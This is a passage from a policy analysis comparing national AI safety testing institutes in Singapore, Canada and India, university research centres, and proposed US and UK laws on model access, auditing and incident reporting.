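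Canada's quickest route to better model access may be through the UK. In October 2026 the two countries agreed to exchange information regularly about frontier models and to explore staff exchanges and coordinated tests, according to Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *Canada and the United Kingdom Renew Their Partnership on Artificial Intelligence Security* (2026). Canadian testers could learn a lot from a few months at the UK institute. But they would probably need a developer's permission to work on an unreleased model there, and the UK's own access had been in doubt only weeks before the agreement.

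### India: a hub with universities as spokes

India announced the IndiaAI Safety Institute in January 2025. It is part of the IndiaAI Mission, a programme of the IT ministry, and has no basis in statute. IndiaAI's *India Takes the Lead* (2025) describes a central hub, with universities, research institutes and private companies taking on projects. The mission also subsidises computing power and the development of Indian models, so the same programme promotes AI companies and contains the institute that would test them.

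When India's cabinet approved 103.7 billion rupees for the country's AI mission in 2024, it allotted only 205 million (about $2.5 million), or 0.2 per cent, to "Safe and Trusted AI" work. The institute is only one part of that work.

The ministry invited partners to apply in 2025. According to a copy of the call on fundsforNGOs, each partner would set up a "cell", and the institute would divide the work among the cells based on their expertise and its own work plan. Testing was one of seven subjects, which also included legal frameworks, training and product development. University staff would still control their academic work, but the institute would decide which team, if any, tested a given kind of model. The call did not settle whether a cell could publish a finding that the institute wanted to keep private.

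Progress has been slow. In September 2025, Nandi (2025) of the Indian think tank Observer Research Foundation still described the institute as proposed. Nandi noted that the mission was supporting projects on bias, auditing tools and methods for making a model forget data. These projects may produce useful tools, but they do not test what the strongest models can do.

India's AI governance guidelines of November 2025 gave the safety institute a clearer place in government. They recommended that it handle technical work alongside a high-level group of ministries and an expert committee to advise that group, while relying mainly on existing laws. The IT ministry set up the high-level group in April 2026 as the AI Governance and Economic Group (AIGEG). The IT minister chairs it, and its members include the chief economic adviser and the top telecoms official, according to IAPP's *Notes from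 the Asia-Pacific region*. News On AIR's *Govt constitutes technology and policy expert committee to support functioning of AIGEG* (2026) reports that the expert committee draws its members from academia, the technology industry and digital policy.

The new group has to decide how much to centralise. Policy Circle's *AI regulation* describes the group's task as designing a single legal framework for AI firms. It argues that spreading responsibility across existing regulators weakens accountability, while a central regulator would need more skilled people than the state has. TRAI had proposed a single authority in 2023.

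Agarwal and Nene (2026) argue in *A Federated Architecture for Sector-Led AI Governance* that each regulator should apply its existing laws to AI in its own sector, because a bank regulator already understands lending and a telecoms regulator understands networks. Agarwal works in the telecoms department and Nene at a defence ministry institute. Under their proposal, national standards bodies would supply shared definitions and tests to keep the sectors consistent. For example, each sector would collect reports of AI failures in a common format, so that analysts could spot a fault that affected both hospitals and power stations. The safety institute and the IT ministry would provide the central group's technical secretariat.

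This is a sensible way to handle AI products, because a bank's lending model and a hospital's diagnostic tool need different tests, and a central office would struggle to understand both. The plan is weaker for frontier models. The same model can help someone write malware, run a bank's customer service and advise on a laboratory experiment, so no sector's regulator has a clear duty to test it before release. Agarwal and Nene accept that their plan needs extensive coordination. Their evidence that it works is an illustrative incident-reporting system, based on their earlier framework, that no agency has yet run.

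The secretariat role could also take staff time away from testing. Staff would prepare papers for a group chaired by the minister whose ministry funds the institute, and a minister's deadlines usually take priority over research.

### How the three compare

| | Singapore | Canada | India |
|---|---|---|---|
| Depth of access | Released models, with talks under way about more | Released models, with possible joint work with the UK | No public sign of pre-deployment access |
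| Elicitation effort | Realistic agent tasks and contests to break safeguards | Too little published to judge | Too little published to judge |
| Replication | Strong, through joint tests and an open-source testing tool | Takes part in joint tests | Partners could repeat each other's work, but the hub divides it by subject |
| Unwelcome findings | Has published weaknesses found in AI agents | Has promised transparent evaluations | No record yet |
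| Skilled staff | University researchers on a grant due to end in 2027 | Strong academic researchers, but a testing team of unknown size | Relies on universities because the state has few evaluators |

Singapore has the best testing record of the three, partly because of its university researchers. Housing the institute in a university is probably not the main reason for its poor access to companies' models, because Canada's testers work inside a ministry and have no better access. Britain started early, had a much larger budget, and had a prime minister who asked the companies for access in person. A small country would find that hard to copy wherever it housed its institute.

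### Two university centres and how they fared

The Software Engineering Institute at Carnegie Mellon University shows that a university centre can last. The US Defense Department has funded it since 1984 under a special contract for federal research centres. US procurement rules let such centres receive secret government information and companies' confidential data, but bar them from competing with private firms for ordinary contracts. Each agreement lasts up to five years, and the department must review whether it still needs the centre before renewing the agreement. The institute has secure facilities and staff with security clearances, so a university can provide both if a government pays for decades.

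It also has a good rule on publication. Since 1988 one of its teams has collected reports of software security flaws and passed them to the companies responsible. The team normally publishes a flaw 45 days after first contacting the company, even if the company has not fixed it. An AI institute could set a similar deadline and leave out details that would help an attacker.

The institute's work on Tor, a network that hides its users' identities, shows the limits of academic freedom under such a contract. In 2014 two of its researchers planned a conference talk on how to identify Tor users cheaply. The organisers cancelled it after the university's lawyers told them neither the university nor the institute had approved the material for release. Tor's developers then found that someone had spent about five months running machines on the network to unmask its users.

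In November 2015 the Tor Project accused the FBI of paying the university at least $1 million for the attack. The FBI called the claim inaccurate, and the university said it received no funding for complying with subpoenas. In February 2016 a federal judge confirmed that the institute had identified a criminal suspect's internet address during research funded by the Defense Department, and that investigators had obtained it by subpoena. The payment remains unproven, but the case shows that a government can use a university's research for purposes its subjects never agreed to, while the researchers cannot publish it. An AI developer might reasonably worry about who else could obtain the transcripts of its tests.

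Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute had more freedom but much less security. The philosopher Nick Bostrom founded it in 2005 to study threats to humanity's long-term future, including advanced AI. It was well funded, and in 2018 the foundation Open Philanthropy recommended a grant of up to about £13 million. But according to the institute's closing statement, Oxford's philosophy faculty froze its fundraising and hiring in 2020, then decided in late 2023 not to renew the remaining staff's contracts. The institute closed on 16 April 2024.

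Bostrom blamed university bureaucracy, while Oxford said only that it regularly reviews how best to organise its research. A racist email that Bostrom had written in the 1990s became public in January 2023 and damaged the institute's reputation, but it cannot explain a freeze that began three years earlier. The institute wrote papers and did not test models for a government, so its closure offers little evidence about political pressure, but it shows that a host can close a centre that still has willing donors. An endowment, which some reformers want for AI institutes, would not have helped much if the faculty still controlled hiring. The institute's group on AI governance fared better because it had left Oxford in 2021 to become an independent nonprofit.

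A government that puts its testers in a university should therefore guarantee in the contract that they can hire and publish, and let the team move to another host with its money and data. These two cases are useful to compare because their outcomes were very different, but two cases cannot show how long a typical university centre lasts.

### Are networks harder to capture?

Supporters of a network argue that nobody can silence it by taking over one office. Suppose five teams test the same model, and each, independently of the others, has a 30 per cent chance of keeping quiet about a danger. The chance that all five keep quiet is 0.3⁵, or about 0.2 per cent.

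That result holds only if the teams are independent of each other. If there is a 20 per cent chance that a shared funder or developer silences all of them at once, the chance that all five stay silent is 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.3⁵, or just over 20 per cent. Adding five more teams would barely change it. In India, the partners would all depend on one hub for their work.

In the international network of institutes, pressure in Washington did not stop the UK institute from publishing reports on American models. But the White House could still ask the few companies that the UK and US institutes both relied on to hold new models back.

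The main argument against networks is that they spread skill and responsibility too thinly. Sixty testers in one building can form a biology team, a cyber team and a team for breaking safeguards. Split among 12 universities, they would work in groups of five, and losing two people could end a line of work. Each group might also assume that another had tested the latest model. Japan had two nuclear safety bodies before the Fukushima accident, and they did not prevent it.

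If a network divides the work by subject, with one university testing for cyber risks and another for biological ones, it has to coordinate its members but gets no second opinion on either risk. A ministry can also suppress all the cyber results by silencing one team. A network resists capture only if at least two capable teams cover each serious risk, with different funders and their own right to publish. It also needs one body with a public duty to ensure that every important model is tested. India's plan has a central body, but so far its main power is to assign work to the partners.

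## Bills and proposals for redesigning AI evaluation bodies

None of the institutes in London, Washington, Singapore, Ottawa and New Delhi has a statutory basis. A bill in the US House of Representatives would give the Washington institute one. Other reformers want compulsory access, licensed private auditors or a permanent endowment.

### A statute for the US centre

On 25 June 2026 the House science committee voted 29–0 for a bill that would establish the centre in law, keep it inside NIST and rename it again, as the Center for AI Security and Innovation. The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Security and Innovation Act* (2026), as introduced, would have the centre test American and foreign models, with developers taking part voluntarily. Most of the bill's main clauses guard against one failure but leave another unaddressed.

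| Clause | What it guards against | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Duties set by Congress | A minister changing the mission by announcement | The director has no fixed term or protection from dismissal |
| Higher pay for technical experts | Loss of expertise | No more than 15 people can receive it |
| Developers must consent before the centre discloses what they share | Developers refusing access | A developer may try to veto findings |
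| No government may use that information to regulate the developer | Developers hiding problems | No exception for an urgent danger |
| No regulatory power | Mission creep into enforcement | Testing stays voluntary |
| The law expires after five years | A poor design becoming permanent | The centre must please whoever will renew it |

Had this law been in force in 2025, the commerce secretary could not have rewritten the centre's mission without Congress. But the director "may" publish an evaluation and is not required to, so the White House's reported order to stop publishing would not have broken the law. The director could send findings directly to the National Security Council and the White House science office, which would help if the Commerce Department wanted to suppress a result, but not if the White House did.

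The consent clause covers information that a developer has "shared with or provided to" the director. A transcript the centre produces by attacking a model is arguably the centre's own work. A developer could reply that everything in the transcript came out of its model, and the centre might not contest this if it wanted access to the developer's next model. Congress could settle the matter by adding one sentence that makes test results the centre's property.

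The bill would also require the director to consult AI developers before publishing any standard or guideline, but it would not require consulting independent researchers. This omission creates a small risk of industry capture and would be easy to fix.

The 15 experts could each earn up to the vice president's official rate, about $290,000 a year. Paying all 15 that much would take roughly $4.4 million, less than a quarter of the $20 million a year that the bill authorises, so the centre would reach the limit on experts before it ran out of money. According to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026), the bill's sponsor, the Republican Jay Obernolte, called $20 million "insufficient". He proposed $100 million and an end to the limit on experts, then withdrew both amendments because nobody yet knew the right figures. FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit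 from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers* reports that the president's science adviser also supported more resources for the centre.

The House Science Committee lists successful amendments that add work on standards for AI agents, research into explaining how models reach their answers, and tracking AI that carries out AI research. All three tasks suit a testing body, but members added them while putting off the extra money, which often leads to mission creep.

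The committee described its changes to the rest of the text as technical, so the main clauses probably survived. None of the 11 AI bills that cleared committee over the summer had reached the House floor by mid-September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). A bill that has not passed when this Congress ends in early January 2027 lapses, and its sponsors would have to reintroduce it in a House with a Democratic majority.

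### Auditors that developers hire

Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan introduced a more ambitious bill in July. It would make outside scrutiny compulsory but leave most of it to private organisations. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) applies to models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, ten times the EU's threshold, and its duties grow with the size of the developer:

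- Every developer of such a model must publish a transparency report when it releases one, including the results of its assessments of catastrophic risk.
- A large developer, with at least $1 billion of AI spending over three years, must also publish a safety framework and hire an outside auditor each year to check that it follows the framework.
- A very large developer, with at least $10 billion of AI spending and more than $5 billion of revenue over three years, must also hire a licensed "independent verification organisation". This verifier judges whether the framework and safeguards are good enough, and reports at least every six months.

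A new under secretary of commerce would license the verifiers. The June draft gave that power to the director of the US centre, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026). The change is better for the centre, because a tester that also licensed private testers would have a reason to defend their work.

Several of the clauses are well designed. The verifier must send its report to the government and the developer at the same time, so the developer does not see unfavorable findings first. Any limit on the verifier's access must appear in the report. The developer must publish a redacted version within 30 days, so a commerce secretary could not suppress the findings just by giving an order to a federal office. State attorneys general can also request the reports and sue.

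A verifier can lose its licence if a model it approved turns out to be inadequately protected, unless it had identified the problem and recommended an adequate fix. This gives the verifier a reason to report defects even though it isn't paid for each one. In Laffont and Tirole's terms, the clause widens the difference between the rewards for reporting and for silence.

Under the bill, the developer would choose and pay its own verifier. The bill bans payment that depends on the result of the yearly compliance audit, but the developer could still hire someone else the next year. If six developers shared three verifiers, with two clients each, a verifier that lost one client over a harsh report would lose half its income. Gujarat's pollution auditors became honest when the plants could no longer choose them, but the bill leaves out that part of the reform. It does let the under secretary order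 an extra assessment to reproduce a verifier's findings, similar to Gujarat's back-checks, but does not require one.

Under the bill, the under secretary would also have to find that each verifier is independent of the AI industry, although the industry would be its main source of income. Evidently to address this difficulty, the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, would report every year on how independent the verifiers are. A simpler solution would be for the under secretary to assign verifiers and pay them from a compulsory levy. The bill already charges large developers a fee, but only to cover the cost of a public register.

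In *The FRONTIER Act Is Congress's Best*, King, a researcher at the think tank Foundation for American Innovation, supports this approach. He points out that Congress would license organisations to judge safety instead of writing technical standards into law, so methods could change along with the models. Private verifiers could also pay market salaries, which the government can't. *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate*, written in the Washington Examiner by one of the people who developed the idea at the organisation Fathom, compares verification to an independent crash test. The comparison goes further than the July text, under which verifiers would judge a developer's framework, governance and safeguards. How much they test the models themselves would depend on the plans they submit for their licences.

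Some supporters of audits want the legislation to go further. Germer (2026), in *The accounting lesson Congress still hasn't applied to AI*, argues that oversight starts too late without records made at the time and truly independent verification. The legislative text partly supports this complaint, since a developer may forbid its compliance auditor to copy documents or even take notes, which would make the audit hard for anyone else to repeat. In a statement on Capitol Releases, Nat Purser of AVERI, a group that promotes AI auditing, praised the "strong auditing provisions" but wanted improvements.

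OpenAI supports the bill's independent audits, according to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*. The company had other reasons to want a federal law, so its support doesn't prove that the audits would be weak. The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) notes that OpenAI's June blueprint would have turned several state laws into federal ones and then overridden the states.

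The July text would stop states from adding their own rules on audits, transparency and incident reports. On 19 November, Trahan's office released an outline of a revised version that would let states keep stronger laws, but it did not release the full text, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). The change matters for independence because a state could then demand better audits if the federal licensing office became too friendly with the industry.

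### Who would investigate an incident?

The FRONTIER Act would make developers report critical safety incidents, such as stolen models or loss of control, within 72 hours. The reports would go to the under secretary in confidence. Congress and the president would get a yearly anonymised summary, the first by January 2028. The clause does not require anyone to publish these summaries.

The same under secretary would license the verifiers. If a verifier missed a danger that later caused harm, the official who had judged that verifier competent would also review the incident. America's transport investigators had a similar problem until Congress moved them out of the department that contained the aviation regulator. An AI investigator would need the same separation, its own power to demand logs, and a duty to publish its findings.

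The House science committee approved a milder bill, H.R. 9333, which would set up a voluntary programme at NIST for reporting flaws in AI and a national database of those flaws. The database would help researchers notice patterns, but because reporting would be voluntary, a company could leave out its worst incident.

Unlike a tester, an investigator of this kind can show a sceptical public something that has already gone wrong. But it comes too late to help the people harmed, and engineers would have good reason to tell it less if it could pass what it learned to prosecutors.

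### Britain's postponed law

In November 2024 Peter Kyle, then British technology secretary, promised legislation that would go further than either American bill. It would have made companies' voluntary testing agreements binding and turned the UK institute into a separate public body. The government postponed the bill in 2025. In December 2025 more than 100 parliamentarians backed a call for binding rules on the most powerful models, and the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research body, has argued for legal rights of access. Ministers have generally replied that existing regulators should handle most AI at the point where people use it.

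Like India's plan for sector regulators, that reply leaves nobody clearly responsible for testing a general model before release. A law could require developers to give the institute each major model, with safeguards off, a fixed time before launch. The institute could then publish criticism without risking its access to the next model. In the worked example, a tester that found a defect had nothing to gain from staying silent once its access was guaranteed.

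The main difficulty is that the companies are American. Britain could make testing a condition of selling a model to British customers, but the condition would not cover a model like Mythos 5.1, which was at first available only to certain US organisations. A developer could also delay its British launch, leaving British businesses to wait while their competitors abroad used the model. And if the White House again asked a developer to hold a model back, the developer might comply even if it faced a British fine.

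### Would compulsion make developers less candid?

A company that is required to give testers access may send lawyers instead of engineers to work with them. A law can specify which version of a model testers get and when, but it can't easily make an engineer mention that the model behaves strangely in one particular configuration. Few legislators would have thought to require by law everything that Anthropic volunteered to government testers in 2025.

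A law requiring developers to help testers could get testers less than a voluntary system would, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose a thorough test needs ten things from a developer. A law can secure five of them, and the other five depend on goodwill. If 80 per cent of developers cooperate fully under a voluntary system and the rest provide nothing, testers get eight on average. If a law guarantees the first five but cuts the chance of getting each of the others to 40 per cent, testers get an average of 5 + 0.4 × 5, or seven.

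By that measure the voluntary system is better, and a compulsory system would do better only if developers still provided more than 60 per cent of the optional help. But the average weights every developer equally, and the voluntary system leaves a fifth of them untested. If the developers with the most to hide are the most likely to refuse, as some of Gujarat's dirtiest plants seem to have been, getting seven things from every developer could easily be worth more than getting ten from most of them.

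Nobody has measured how much a compulsory AI test would reduce companies' candour. The older cases suggest that companies worry more about what an examiner will do with information than about having to provide it. Boeing gave fragmented information to a regulator that could delay its new aircraft. Manufacturers are more forthcoming with the National Transportation Safety Board, which can demand documents but can't punish companies. The comparison is imperfect because a company has other reasons to cooperate after a fatal crash.

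Each of the two American bills contains half of a possible solution. The AI Security and Innovation Act protects what developers share but does not require them to share anything. The FRONTIER Act compels access, but a verifier that finds an imminent catastrophic risk must refer it to the commerce secretary within 72 hours, and the secretary can order the model suspended. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office, a first order lasts up to 45 days and a final one up to 90, with penalties of up to $10 million a day for disobeying. The prospect of suspension gives developers much more reason to hide a result.

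A law could compel access and still forbid officials to use the results against a developer, except where lives are in immediate danger or the developer has concealed something. But a government might then learn of a serious, though less urgent, problem and have to wait for the developer to fix it. Publication would put some pressure on the developer in the meantime.

Fines also have to be large enough to deter companies. Under the FRONTIER Act, a developer that obstructs its verifier can be fined up to $1 million per violation per day. That is about 22 per cent of daily revenue for a company that only just qualifies as very large, which takes in about $4.6 million a day, but less than 0.4 per cent for one with yearly revenue of $100 billion.

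### Can a statute freeze a bad design?

India's government changed its telecom regulator's law by decree when the law blocked something it wanted to do. A statute can therefore be easier to change than its critics fear, which also means it can offer less protection than its supporters hope. Congress moves more slowly, so a mistake in an American statute could last for years, and both bills contain likely mistakes.

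The FRONTIER Act lets the under secretary raise its threshold of 10^26 operations, but not lower it. Suppose that better methods cut the computing needed for a given ability to a third each year. After two years, a developer could match a model that once needed 10^26 operations with about 1.1 × 10^25. The new model would be just as dangerous but would fall outside the law, and only Congress could lower the threshold to cover it. The AI Security and Innovation Act handles this better because it requires the centre's director to define the models it covers by what they can do, and to update the definition as needed.

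The limit of 15 experts has the opposite problem, because it fixes in law a number that its own sponsor thinks may be wrong. The five-year expiry would at least force Congress to revisit such choices. But a director who needs a renewal in the fifth year has a reason to avoid upsetting the majority party in the fourth, and good staff may leave before they know whether their jobs will continue. A compulsory public review after five years, with the law continuing unless Congress votes to end it, would give Congress the same chance to correct mistakes and put less pressure on the centre.

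### An institute with its own money

*Building the Analytical Infrastructure for Governing Frontier AI Development* (Wallsten, 2026) proposes a freestanding institute, entirely separate from ministers, universities and companies. Wallsten heads the Technology Policy Institute, a think tank in Washington. The proposed institute would have about 14 resident scholars and $12 million a year, and donors would give it an endowment they could never take back. The scholars would choose their own subjects and work away from any political capital.

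This institute would study the incentives of companies and governments, whether developers' safety frameworks change their behaviour, and what happened in past incidents. It would not test AI models. Wallsten bases the proposal on the RAND Corporation, whose researchers helped develop ideas such as deterrence in the early decades of nuclear weapons. Wallsten argues that AI policy has no comparable set of ideas, and that people even use "AI safety" to mean at least four different things.

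The proposal gives strong protection against both kinds of capture, because nobody could threaten the budget and the scholars would study a subject that requires no company's permission. An endowed testing body would still have to ask developers for their models, and it would need far more money. If each body spent 4 per cent of its endowment a year, Wallsten's institute would need $300 million, while a tester with the $100 million a year that Obernolte proposed for the US centre would need $2.5 billion. The tester's costs could also grow much faster than its investments if each generation of models took more computing power to test.

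Permanent funding also means that no minister, donor or customer could stop the scholars if they drifted into work that helped nobody. Wallsten accepts that the whole idea might be wrong, and considers whether expanding existing institutions or relying on many different ones would be better.

A small endowed institute could still be useful alongside a government tester. It could track which models the tester had tested, how long each report took to appear and which promised reports never did. It would have to rely on public records because it would have no power to demand others, so the government would need to publish at least a list of the tests it had carried out.
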